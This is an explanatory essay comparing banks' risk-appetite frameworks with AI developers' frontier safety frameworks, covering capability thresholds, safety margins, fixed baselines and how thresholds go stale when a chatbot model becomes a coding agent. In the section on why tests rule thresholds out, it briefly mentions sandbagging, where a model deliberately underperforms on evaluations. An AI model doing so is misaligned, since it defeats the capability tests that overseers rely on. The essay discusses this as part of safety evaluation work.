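# How AI developers set risk thresholds and revise them when product lines change

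## Risk capacity, risk appetite and AI capability thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit, set in advance, beyond which an organisation must stop or take further action. Banks set most of theirs as sums of money. The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, mostly set theirs by describing an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a beginner make a known biological weapon, and promise stronger protection once a model has it.

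Limits of either kind can go out of date. If a developer set its limits when it sold a chatbot that answers questions in text, they may no longer hold once it also sells a coding agent that writes and runs programs and works through long tasks with little supervision. The AI industry is roughly in this position. In announcing the third version of its rules, Anthropic (2026) recalled that language models were essentially chat interfaces when it wrote the first in September 2023. They now browse the web, run code, use computers and take several steps on their own, and Anthropic believes each new ability has brought new risks.

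### Four terms from banking

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from finance. The Financial Stability Board's *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) gave banks and their supervisors common definitions because the same terms meant different things in different countries and sometimes within a single bank. The Board, an international body that works on financial regulation, was mainly concerned with institutions whose failure would endanger the whole financial system.

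**Risk capacity** is the most risk an organisation could bear before it breaches a hard constraint such as solvency or law. The Board counts a bank's computer systems, the expertise of its staff and its obligations to depositors and other customers among these constraints, along with capital and cash. **Risk appetite** is the amount and types of risk an organisation chooses to take, within its capacity, to reach its goals. A **risk limit** is a measurable cap the organisation sets to apply its risk appetite to one business line, product or type of risk. The **risk profile** is the risk the organisation is carrying at a given time, which, like capacity, it has to assess rather than choose.

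A couple with £20,000 in savings can illustrate all four. They need £8,000 to be sure of paying the mortgage through six months without wages, so their capacity is the £12,000 they could lose before they were in real trouble. Their appetite is smaller: they agree to risk no more than £5,000, and nothing on schemes they do not understand. They divide the £5,000 into limits, a possible loss of £3,500 on a share fund and £1,500 on a cousin's café. At present a bad year would cost them about £2,000 on the fund and £1,000 on the café, so their profile is £3,000, which is within their limits, appetite and capacity. Then the cousin asks them to guarantee a loan for a second café. They put in no more cash and the £1,500 limit is formally unchanged, but they set it for a stake in the business, and a guarantee can cost them far more.

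Many people also use the term "risk tolerance", but the Financial Stability Board notes in a footnote that authors give it slightly different meanings. The Board itself uses only "appetite" and "limits".

The scheme carries over to AI only in part. A bank's limit caps an amount, whereas a developer that reaches one of its thresholds may often continue if it has the right protections. Capacity is the harder term to transfer, because most of the harm at issue would fall on people outside the company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main set of rules on dangerous abilities, covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The company's solvency is a poor guide to how much of that risk it could properly take. To use the idea of capacity, a developer would have to rely on the part of the Board's definition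 that concerns obligations to other people.

### What a frontier safety framework contains

A **frontier safety framework** is a developer's published rules for assessing and managing severe risks from its most capable models. Its core is a conditional promise, which Anthropic calls an if-then commitment. The "if" is a **capability threshold**, a described level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. The "then" is a **safeguard threshold**, the standard that protective measures must meet before the developer may use or release such a model. These measures include filters that block dangerous requests and security against the theft of a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which anyone with suitable computers could use to run the model. For example, Anthropic tied a stricter set of safeguards, its AI Safety Level 3, largely to the risk that people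 with modest resources and expertise would misuse a model to make chemical or biological weapons. It put those safeguards into effect for the relevant models in May 2025.

Developers often state the "if" in terms of **uplift**, the extra ability a model gives a person compared with a stated baseline of other tools. Measured uplift depends heavily on that baseline. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, so this year's model is not measured against last year's.

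Four documents matter most. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since July 2026, combines recommendations for the whole industry with a roadmap of the company's own safety goals and a duty to publish regular risk reports. The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, contains the company's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI that improves itself. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, though OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) introduced its third version in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, and in April 2026 the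 company added a lower tier of thresholds for less extreme risks.

Developers often revise these policies. METR, a research organisation that also tests AI models, keeps an index, *Published company policies*, that lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023, five of them from 2026. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after an upcoming model, Astra, had neared the framework's most serious threshold for cyberattack.

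Such frameworks are common among leading developers but far from universal. Sixteen companies agreed to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Only nine of the twelve used capability thresholds; Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA used other approaches. Nine companies named conditions under which they would hold back a release, and eight named conditions under which they would halt development. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories, including Mistral AI, that had not yet published a framework.

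A developer can also have a framework without being bound by it. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored the same number of developers, found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or to check afterwards whether it had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median.

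A threshold can affect any of three decisions: whether to continue training a model, whether to use it inside the company and whether to release it. When a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level, the company must have adequate safeguards before releasing it and suitable security while developing it. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whatever its plans for release. A model that staff run at scale, with access to the company's own systems, can do damage before any customer uses it. Before Google DeepMind launches a model that has reached a relevant threshold, it reviews a safety case, a detailed argument that it has reduced the risks to a manageable level. Flynn and colleagues extended that review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

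### One model from test to release

A hypothetical developer has a model called Heron and follows a process similar to the one in OpenAI's two frameworks. Heron would cross the developer's cyberattack threshold if it could attack a reasonably well-defended system from start to finish without human help.

The team begins with quick automated tests, having decided beforehand which scores would be significant. A low score helps to rule out that Heron has crossed the threshold, but a high score does not prove that it has, because the tests only approximate the ability in question. The team also treats Heron's performance in any single round as a lower bound on its ability. Better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in many steps, may get better results from the same model a month later.

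Heron scores high, so the developer brings in security experts and an outside testing firm. In their tests, Heron breaks into two of three practice networks, needing a hint on one of them. No single result shows whether Heron has crossed the threshold, so the staff have to judge the evidence as a whole. They cannot rule out that it has, and they decide to proceed as if it had. This is one way to keep a **safety margin**, the distance between the point where a developer acts and the point where harm becomes likely. OpenAI reasoned in the same way about Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), announcing that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level.

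Heron's muddle may well be normal. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests it can run, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but that these results fall well short of showing that the risk is high. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they end.

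The developer then trains Heron to refuse requests for attacks, adds filters, watches for misuse and tightens the security around the weights, and checks whether these measures meet its safeguard threshold. The risk that remains after the safeguards are applied is the **residual risk**. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a group of internal safety leaders reads one report on what the model can do and another on how well the safeguards work, then makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. If the leadership finds the residual risk too high, it holds the model back until further measures are in place. The level of residual risk it will accept is the closest equivalent in an AI developer's rules to a bank's risk appetite, although a bank would usually express much more of it in figures.

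Heron passes, and the developer releases it in a chatbot. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI also writes down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. Heron's developer might write that a person has to carry out every step Heron suggests, since the chatbot can only produce text. Six months later, the developer puts Heron into a coding agent.

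### New models, new products and new thresholds

A **model family** consists of models that share a training origin or that a developer builds as one series. A **product line** consists of the products through which a developer offers its models, such as a chatbot, a coding agent or downloadable weights. The menu on OpenAI's *Safety* page, for example, lists GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol under research, and ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex under products. Either can change without the other, as when a developer puts a new model into an existing chatbot or builds a new agent on an existing model.

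The second of these changes is easier to miss because developers test models against capability thresholds, and they already have the test results for an old model. But the danger depends partly on what the product allows the model to do. OpenAI recognizes this for models under the EU's AI Act. It commits to reassess a model's risks and update its report if the way people use the model, or the way OpenAI has built it into other systems, undermines the case for calling those risks acceptable.

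A **reassessment** tests a model or product again against an unchanged threshold, while a **reset** changes the threshold's definition, level, scope or required safeguards. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers the two in separate parts. OpenAI may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risk profile has changed, but if it makes a material amendment to the framework, it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. Both can appear in one document. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, contains assessments of particular models and two updated thresholds, one for the automation of AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons.

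Retesting a model and raising the threshold can both lead a developer to report that the model is below the threshold. If the developer tests Heron again inside the coding agent and it fails to break into any of the three networks, the developer has learned something about what Heron can do in that product. If the developer raises the threshold from reasonably well-defended systems to heavily defended ones, Heron may fall below it even though its capabilities have not changed.

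A developer still has to reset a **stale threshold**, which is one that no longer tracks the risk it was meant to limit. Suppose the developer's old threshold for the chatbot was based on how well a model could explain an attack to a beginner. A coding agent that explained attacks badly but carried them out well would pass that test every time. The developer should first test the agent, with all its tools switched on, against the existing limits, and then check whether those limits cover the harm the agent could now do. If they don't, the developer learns very little from a pass and has to rewrite the threshold.

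## How a firm sets its risk appetite within its risk capacity

To set its limits, a bank estimates how much it could lose, chooses to risk less than that, and divides the smaller amount among its businesses. Supervisors began to press for this after the 2008 financial crisis, but progress was slow. In 2011 the Financial Stability Board concluded that few institutions had a working system that both they and their supervisors could measure, and in 2013 it issued principles meant to fix that. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, began in 2010 to tell large banks informally what it expected of them. In 2014 it turned those expectations into written minimum requirements, called "heightened standards".

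### From capacity to limits

Suppose a bank has three businesses: mortgages, loans to companies and a trading desk. It holds £520 million of capital, the money from its owners and past profits that absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. The law requires it to hold at least £400 million, so today it could lose £120 million. To find out what it could lose in bad times, the bank runs a stress test, which estimates what a severe but believable recession would do to its accounts. In the test, its remaining loans become riskier and the legal minimum rises to £420 million. Its risk capacity is therefore £100 million.

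Capital is only one constraint. A bank can run out of cash first, and the Financial Stability Board suggests testing for a year in which nobody will lend to it without security. A lack of skill can limit a bank even sooner. Portilla (2013) wrote in *IIF Response to FSB's Principles for Effective Risk Appetite Framework*, on behalf of the Institute of International Finance, an association of financial firms, that expertise and data systems often limit a bank in a particular product. He thought the draft principles defined capacity too narrowly, and the Board widened the definition in the final version. So the bank in the example may have £100 million to lose and still have no capacity for a product that none of its staff knows how to price.

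The directors set the risk appetite at £60 million. They commit to running the bank so that the recession in the stress test would cost it no more than that, and they record the decision in a **risk appetite statement**, which sets out how much risk, and of what types, the bank will accept or avoid. The Financial Stability Board wants the statement to give a maximum for each important risk and the bank's reasons for taking some risks and avoiding others. It also wants a written description of risks that are hard to measure, such as misconduct and damage to reputation, although the OCC (2026) has since removed references to reputation risk from its own rules. The statement should also record the assumptions behind the business plan at the time the directors approved it, so that a later reader can tell which assumption has failed.

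The bank then divides the £60 million into three limits of £20 million, which are equal here to keep the sums simple. Each limit caps what a business would lose in the test recession, so the trading desk can exceed its limit before it has lost any money. A real bank would divide the total according to its plans, and would also cap its exposure to any one borrower, industry or country. It may look at what its rivals and regulators allow, but the Financial Stability Board warns against simply copying either.

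Finally, staff estimate the risk profile and compare it with the limits. All the figures here are in millions of pounds.

| Business | Limit | Estimated loss, January | Estimated loss, April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | 20 | 14 | 14 |
| Company loans | 20 | 17 | 17 |
| Trading | 20 | 12 | 23 |
| Whole bank | 60 | 43 | 54 |

Between January and April the trading desk bought bonds that would lose value quickly in a recession. The bank as a whole is still within its risk appetite, but the desk is £3 million over its limit.

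### Why the bank holds back 40

Neither the Financial Stability Board nor the OCC prescribes the size of the gap between appetite and capacity, so it is a matter of judgement. The OCC does expect a bank to leave room for buffers and to set limits that prompt it to cut risk before its capital, cash or earnings are in danger.

Some of the £40 million covers errors in the bank's estimates. If the recession caused a loss 50% higher than the bank expected, the bank would lose £90 million and remain above its legal minimum. A loss two-thirds higher than expected would bring it down to the minimum. But the £100 million capacity is also an estimate. If the true capacity were £80 million, a loss one-third higher than expected would bring the bank to the minimum.

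Losses also tend to happen together. Three limits of £20 million allow for a year in which every business loses that much, but they may not allow for losses in one business making losses in another worse. Suppose each business worked out its figure assuming the other two would not be in trouble, and then property prices collapse. Homeowners default, builders who borrowed from the bank fail, and the trading desk has to sell property bonds when hardly anyone is buying. Each business loses £28 million, so the bank loses £84 million. The Financial Stability Board therefore wants stress tests of the whole institution as well as of its parts.

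A common cause also makes the full loss far more likely. Suppose each of the three businesses loses £20 million in one year out of 20. All three would have that loss in the same year only once in 8,000 years (20 × 20 × 20) if their losses were independent, but once in 20 years if the same recessions caused them all.

Adding up the limits can also overstate the bank's risk. Portilla pointed out that one business may offset another, as when the trading desk holds contracts that gain value when the mortgages lose it. If the bank cut the desk's limit and the desk sold those contracts, the bank's total risk would rise. He called limits "non-additive" for this reason. The OCC expects the combined limits of the businesses to stay within the bank's overall limits. Simple addition is the easiest way to check this, but it is cautious only if losses in one business do not worsen losses in another.

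The bank also needs time to react. Suppose a real recession has cost it £60 million and the losses are growing by £3 million a week. Staff take two weeks to confirm the figures, the directors take one to decide and the traders take six to sell. By then the bank has lost another £27 million, which leaves £13 million for every other kind of error. If it had relied on a quarterly report to spot the losses, it could have lost £39 million before anyone began to act.

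The same £40 million has to cover all three dangers, so the bank should not count the full amount against each one. Holding it back is expensive, because the bank could have lent against it. A bank with fast reporting, easily sold assets and long records of past losses can reasonably hold back less. A bank entering a business it barely knows should hold back more, although it will also find the right amount hardest to estimate.

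### Who decides, and who hears about a breach

Under the Financial Stability Board's principles, a firm's chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer develop its risk appetite together, and the directors approve it. The executives translate it into limits. Business heads must keep to those limits and answer for the risks they take, while the chief risk officer monitors them independently. Internal auditors or outside assessors check whether the arrangement works.

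At some institutions, directors merely "receive" or "note" a risk appetite statement that management has already approved. The Financial Stability Board observed that directors tend to understand the statement better when they have to approve it. It advises supervisors to read board minutes and question directors to check that they scrutinized management's proposal before approving it.

The OCC gives more detail on how to keep the risk staff independent. Nobody who runs a revenue-earning business may oversee them. The chief risk executive can go directly to the directors or their risk committee at any time, and the directors or the committee approve that executive's appointment, removal and pay. If the risk staff and the chief executive differ significantly over how large a risk is, the directors must hear about it. The OCC also expects banks to prohibit pay schemes that encourage inappropriate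 risks, since a trader whose bonus depends on a position may be reluctant to say it is too big.

When the trading desk goes over its limit in April, its head should promptly tell the risk officer and senior management. The risk officer then judges whether the breach could push the whole bank over its appetite. With £54 million of the £60 million used, it probably could, so the chief executive and the directors should be told too. The OCC expects a bank to sort breaches by severity, to decide in advance when to inform the OCC itself, and to write down how it resolved each one. The people responsible should face consequences that reflect how large the breach was and whether it had happened before.

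The desk can sell bonds until its estimated loss is back under £20 million, or the bank can raise the desk's limit. The Financial Stability Board accepts raising the limit in principle, with the approval of senior management and the directors as appropriate, provided that the bank stays within its overall appetite. Mortgages are using only £14 million of their £20 million limit, so the bank could move £3 million of the unused room to trading. The mortgage limit would fall to £17 million, the trading limit would rise to £23 million, and the third limit would stay at £20 million. This would end the breach without the desk selling any bonds.

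That may be sensible if the mortgage business doesn't need the room. But if the bank does it every time the desk goes over its limit, the limit doesn't really restrict trading. Raising the £60 million is a more serious step, which the directors have to approve. The Financial Stability Board also expects them to discuss any material change in appetite with the bank's supervisor.

### How often a bank must review its appetite

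The Financial Stability Board sets no fixed interval for reviews. It says the system should be able to adapt to changes in the business and its markets, and that directors should consider risk appetite whenever they discuss a merger, an acquisition or growth in a product. Internal auditors should assess the system "periodically". Norman Marks, a retired chief risk officer and auditor, quoted a stricter wording, apparently from the consultation draft, that called for this assessment at least once a year.

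The OCC is more exact and expects the directors or their risk committee to review and approve the risk appetite statement at least annually. They should do so more often if the size and volatility of the risks call for it, or if the bank's business model, strategy, risk profile or markets change materially. Risk staff report to them at least quarterly on how the risk profile compares with the appetite, and the businesses check their own limits at least as often. Every year, risk staff must also update the bank's wider rules on risk, and auditors or an outside party must assess those rules.

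These are minimums, and the example shows why a bank might need to do more. Quarterly reports are adequate for mortgages, which change slowly, but a trading desk can double its risk in a few days, so the OCC wants more frequent monitoring where risks are large or volatile. An annual review can also be too infrequent. If the directors approve the statement in January and the bank changes its strategy in March, they should review it again before the following January. But somebody has to notice that the change is material, and the standards do not define how large a change has to be.

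The OCC may soon apply these duties to far fewer banks. They now cover banks with at least $50 billion in assets, and in December the OCC (2025) proposed raising that threshold to $700 billion. According to Orrick's *OCC moves to raise asset threshold for heightened oversight* (2026), this would cut the number of covered banks from 38 to eight. The OCC argued that its standards were too prescriptive and took directors' time away from their main responsibilities, such as overseeing strategy and major risks. It still expects the other banks to manage risk robustly, in ways that suit their business, and it would keep the power to apply the standards to a smaller bank with highly complex operations.

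The proposal would itself reset the threshold, because the regulator judged that the old one was in the wrong place. Thirty banks would drop out although their risks had not changed. In late August 2026 the OCC standards still had the $50 billion figure.

Under a rule in force from November 2026, bank examiners can formally criticise a bank only for violating banking law or for practices that could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm, according to National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Standards for Unsafe or Unsound Practices and MRAs* (2026). Examiners would probably find it harder to formally criticise a bank just for holding its annual review late.

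### Is risk appetite a usable idea?

Marks has doubted the concept of risk appetite for more than twenty years. His main complaint is that risk does not come in amounts. An organisation may face injuries to its staff, lawsuits, stolen data and swings in exchange rates, and he sees no sensible way to add these into one figure. In *Risk Appetite & Common Sense*, he recalls advising a charity that sent people into war zones. The chair of its audit committee wanted to know what the charity's risk appetite should be and whether the charity was exceeding it. Marks could not see how to add the chances of staff dying in Gaza, Yemen and Sudan to the chance of someone stealing the food, or how the charity could use the total to decide when to bring its people home.

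He also objects to setting a separate appetite for each type of risk, because most decisions involve several types at once. He dismisses statements that a company has a "modest appetite" for something, which he thinks change nobody's mind. He also objects that a fixed appetite ignores reward, because someone who would not bet $50 to win $50 might gladly bet it to win $1 million.

A bank might express its risk appetite by capping loans at 70% of its assets. *Do Risk Appetite Statements Add Value?* (Marks, 2019) points out that this figure combines the business of many units and countries, so a loan officer in Guyana cannot use it to decide whether to approve a particular loan. The paper cites a survey by the consultancy Baringa Partners in which only about 10% of respondents strongly agreed that risk appetite statements were part of business decisions, while nearly 40% disagreed.

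Some of this does not apply to the version of risk appetite that banks use. The Financial Stability Board wants measures that a bank can break down into limits for each business, and does not ask for a single number to cover everything. Marks (2021), in *Another Look at Risk Appetite*, noted that companies had limits on credit, trading and spending long before anyone talked about risk appetite. He said he would write a document listing the policies and limits that guide managers in each area and how exceptions are handled. A bank supervisor would recognise much of that, so the disagreement is partly about terminology. Marks himself accepted, in *What is risk appetite and how does it differ from risk tolerance?*, that financial firms could not ignore the concept, flawed or not, because regulators insist on it.

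Marks and the supervisors disagree mainly over whether a large enough reward justifies going over a limit. Marks thinks it does, and that a rigid limit also limits success. The supervisors have the better argument, at least for banks. The person who bets $50 risks their own money, but a bank's managers are largely betting with other people's, and if the bank is big enough, its failure hurts people who never dealt with it. One practitioner Marks quoted similarly said that British regulators want to understand each institution's risk appetite to know how much it could add to the risk to the whole economy.

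Breaking a limit looks most rewarding in a boom, when managers are most afraid of missing out, so a limit that managers can override whenever the expected profit is high enough will fail when the bank most needs it. In January 2026, the Global Association of Risk Professionals (GARP) published a defence of risk appetite statements on roughly these grounds, arguing that instinct is hard to audit and tends to fail when managers fear missing out.

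Marks's point about the loan officer is better supported. IACPM and PwC's *Risk Appetite Frameworks* (2014) surveyed 78 banks and insurers, and 60% rated their firm-wide arrangements as leading or highly developed. But 60% also rated their arrangements in lower-level businesses, such as credit cards and car loans, as less than adequate. The most common difficulty, named by 68%, was dividing the appetite among the parts of the firm. Most respondents were responsible for building these systems and nobody checked their answers, so they may have overrated the firm-wide arrangements. They had much less reason to exaggerate the failings lower down.

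Another practitioner in Marks's discussion told him that the conversation between directors and management about where the boundaries lie matters more than the statement itself, which can be very simple. This is probably the best argument for having a risk appetite statement when risks are hard to measure. But the conversation does little for the loan officer, who wasn't part of it and needs a limit she can apply.

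The £60 million figure in the example is meaningful because the bank measures its losses in money and the law sets a minimum for its capital. Marks's charity had neither a common unit for its losses nor a legal minimum to stay above, so his objection is hard to answer in its case. An AI developer worried that its model could help someone cause thousands of deaths is more like the charity than the bank.

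## How AI developers derive their thresholds

A bank can judge its risk capacity largely by its capital. An AI developer needs another measure, because its balance sheet shows how much it could pay in damages, which has little to do with how much harm its models could do to people who never dealt with the company.

### What stands in for capacity

The usual methods of risk management don't establish how much risk to people an AI developer should accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a standard technique called risk-bearing capacity, which estimates how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its own stability or long-term goals. Safety engineers define risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, so a developer that uses their definition has to base its threshold on that harm rather than on what the company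 can withstand.

A developer could start with the level of risk that society tolerates in other industries. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) collected examples in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a plant's risk of killing a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million per year. American aviation rules allow a chance of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a plane from continuing its flight and landing safely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits range from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country.

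Accepted levels of risk vary so widely that a developer can't simply look up what society tolerates. Most regulators appear to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and few appear to have weighed costs against benefits systematically. Koessler and colleagues suspect that copying won't work for AI, because there may be no other industry with comparable benefits. They consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the threshold.

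Legislators have supplied a threshold for how severe an event must be to count as a catastrophe. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, concerns foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to a catastrophe. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, that means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage to property. An earlier Assembly analysis of the same bill gave the casualty figure as more than 100 people. A figure that halves between drafts is plainly a political choice, though a developer gains something from using a figure it did not choose itself. The definition also covers only half the problem, because it leaves open how often such events may happen.

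A developer can also ask how much its model adds to existing risks. European transport regulators make a similar comparison when they require a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones. California's definition of catastrophic risk also contains a comparison. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it excludes risks from publicly accessible information and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

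A complete limit would specify a severity, a frequency and a baseline for comparison. The frequency is the hardest to set, and the EU leaves it to the companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable under the EU's code of practice for the most capable models. In practice, a company makes that decision on behalf of the people it might harm. Developers must, however, define measurable risk tiers in advance, so that they cannot adjust their tolerance just before a release.

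### From severe harm to risk tiers

In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI defines severe harm using figures close to California's. The definition includes an incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage or losses. OpenAI then describes scenarios in which a model might lead to such an incident through cyberattack, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation or loss of control over the model.

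Developers try to work backwards from a harm to an ability that staff can test. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) explains this step most clearly. The company analyses the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then sets each critical threshold at the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause that harm. Suppose a criminal group wants to cut off a city's electricity. It has to find a flaw in the control system, write a program that exploits the flaw, get in unnoticed and stay there long enough to do damage. If such groups can already do everything except find the flaw, a model that reliably finds flaws would enable them to carry out the attack, so the developer should set its threshold at that ability.

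Some dangers never get a threshold of this kind. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI fully tracks a capability only if it could plausibly cause severe harm, tests can measure it, and the harm would be new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025 because it did not meet these criteria. The framework OpenAI wrote to meet its legal duties covers the subject again as harmful manipulation, but OpenAI calls its approach there exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing before release.

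For cyberattack and weapons, OpenAI defines three tiers, which in simplified form are:

| Tier | Cyberattack | Biological and chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help equivalent to public resources, or technical help with known methods of attack | Little advantage over public information, or minor uplift for experts |
| 2 | Substantial uplift for small organisations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Meaningful help for a novice, compared with the tools of 2021, in making a known threat |
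| 3 | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or planning and carrying out new kinds of attack from a general instruction | Helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the full process of making a biological one without human help |

Tiers 2 and 3 closely match the High and Critical levels of the Preparedness Framework. The framework's threshold for severe harm is far higher, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, yet the capabilities that trigger safeguards are almost the same. That may be reasonable, because a novice who can make a known pathogen might kill 60 people or 6,000. But it suggests that OpenAI uses the number of deaths mainly to choose which scenarios to consider, and relies on it little to set its capability thresholds. The High and Critical levels differ more in the kind of change they describe.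 A High model makes existing dangers significantly worse, while a Critical model creates a danger with no ready precedent.

### The 2021 baseline

Suppose a novice using the tools of 2021 has a 1% chance of making a known biological agent, and each year's new model adds one percentage point. The developer considers an increase of three points meaningful and sets its threshold there. The third model reaches the threshold if the developer compares it with the tools of 2021. If the developer instead compares each model with the one before, the increase is always one point and no model reaches the threshold, even though the novice's chance is 11% by the tenth model.

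Ziosi and colleagues use the term "boiling frog" for the risk that developers miss a gradual increase in danger because the baseline they compare models with keeps moving. They found that some developers compare their models with human performance, while others use an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a rival's. OpenAI avoids this problem in its biological threshold by fixing the baseline at 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. It does so because it requires a tracked harm to be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with existing tools and no frontier AI. OpenAI also uses a fixed baseline for AI that speeds up AI research, measuring the gain against its researchers' work in 2024.

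OpenAI has not tied every tier to a fixed baseline. Its second cyber tier refers to "existing bottlenecks" without giving a date, and the lowest tiers refer to public resources, which improve every year and now include AI models that anyone can download. A model could therefore give far more help than its predecessors and still stay in Tier 1.

A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. It becomes harder to test against over time, because researchers need a comparison group of people who work without tools that have been in common use for years and who haven't already learned from them. It also doesn't measure how much difference a particular release would make. If an equally capable model is already free to download, withholding another prevents little harm. Google considers other public models when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Comparing a release with existing models is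 a sensible way to judge it, but this doesn't reveal when a series of small increases in risk has added up to a large one, so a developer that uses this method also needs a fixed baseline.

Koessler and colleagues accept that developers will usually have to measure the increase in risk, since cyberattacks and attempts to make weapons happened before AI. But they want the increase stated in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Likewise, the claim that a model makes some attack 10% more likely means little without the number of attacks that would have happened anyway.

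### Why a test can rule a threshold out but not in

OpenAI's automated tests are only proxies for the abilities in its thresholds. It would be unethical to let novices make a biological weapon to find out whether a model helps them, so the company tests models on parts of the job, such as fixing problems in laboratory work. These tests cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of the biological agent.

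A model that can't do an essential part of a dangerous task can't do the whole task, but a model that can do that part may still fail at another. Suppose that 10 of 100 models could guide a novice through making a weapon. All 10 pass a quiz on laboratory problems, and so do 45 of the other 90, which know the theory but couldn't guide the novice through the whole process. The developer can clear any model that fails the quiz, but a model that passes has only a 10 in 55 chance, or about 18%, of being dangerous. To learn more about the models that pass, the developer needs slower evidence, such as tests by human experts or trials in a real laboratory.

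Clearing a model that fails the test is safe only if the test brings out everything the model can do. OpenAI tries to achieve this by testing a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, at the highest settings and with the best available supporting software. It also watches for **sandbagging**, in which a model performs worse in a test than it would in real use. Even so, the company treats any single result as a lower bound on the model's ability, and a lower bound can't by itself show that the ability is low. A low score therefore justifies clearing the model only if it falls short of the threshold by more than better software or prompting could plausibly add.

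That gap is one form of safety margin. Google adds another, which it calls alert thresholds, that should give warning before a model reaches a critical level. Suppose the critical level corresponds to a score of 70, scores rise by five points a month and the developer tests every three months. An alert at 65 could come too late, because a model that scored 64 in one round might score 79 in the next. An alert at 55 would be just early enough. If progress then doubled to 10 points a month, the developer would have to lower the alert to 40 or test more often. Google says it may do either if its buffer no longer looks adequate.

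OpenAI's best-known safety margin is its policy of treating a model as over a threshold when it cannot rule this out. The case for this policy is that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards does much more harm than putting unnecessary safeguards on a harmless one. If it does 100 times as much harm, the developer should add safeguards once the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 1%. If the developer waited until danger was more likely than not, it would release models without safeguards even when they had a 40% chance of being dangerous.

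The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) assigns the burden of proof similarly. Developers that sign it accept that they will often need at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out a serious risk.

The policy can produce false alarms, and safeguards against misuse also hinder honest biologists and security researchers. The policy also becomes less informative as models improve, because once a developer can no longer clear any new model, every assessment gives the same result. But developers can correct a false alarm when better evidence arrives. In Astra's case, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* instead confirmed in September that the model met the Critical threshold for cyberattack.

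OpenAI offers the policy as an example of what it has done and does not promise to follow it every time. It also does not say how large its margins are. METR's template for frameworks under the EU code likewise calls for "appropriate safety margins" to account for uncertainty. This wording lets the developer choose the size of the margins, much as bank supervisors let a bank choose the gap between its risk appetite and its risk capacity.

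### The case for explicit probabilities

OpenAI's report on a model's safeguards lists the ways harm could occur in the planned release and the measures against each, then assesses the remaining risk. The company considers the scale and probability of the harm when deciding whether to accept that risk. It says it estimates both for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but does not say in its framework what probability it would accept.

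Google's rules have the same gap. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave them 4% for setting a risk tolerance, on the grounds that terms such as "acceptable" left too much to the company's discretion. It recommended that Google state the maximum risk it would accept in each area, ideally as a probability and a severity.

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues argued for risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm. They distinguish these from capability thresholds, which they consider an imperfect proxy for risk because harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. They thought developers were asking whether a capability could cause a disaster and neglecting how likely it was to do so. That can make a threshold too loose, or too strict, for instance when the people who would misuse a model have no access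 to it.

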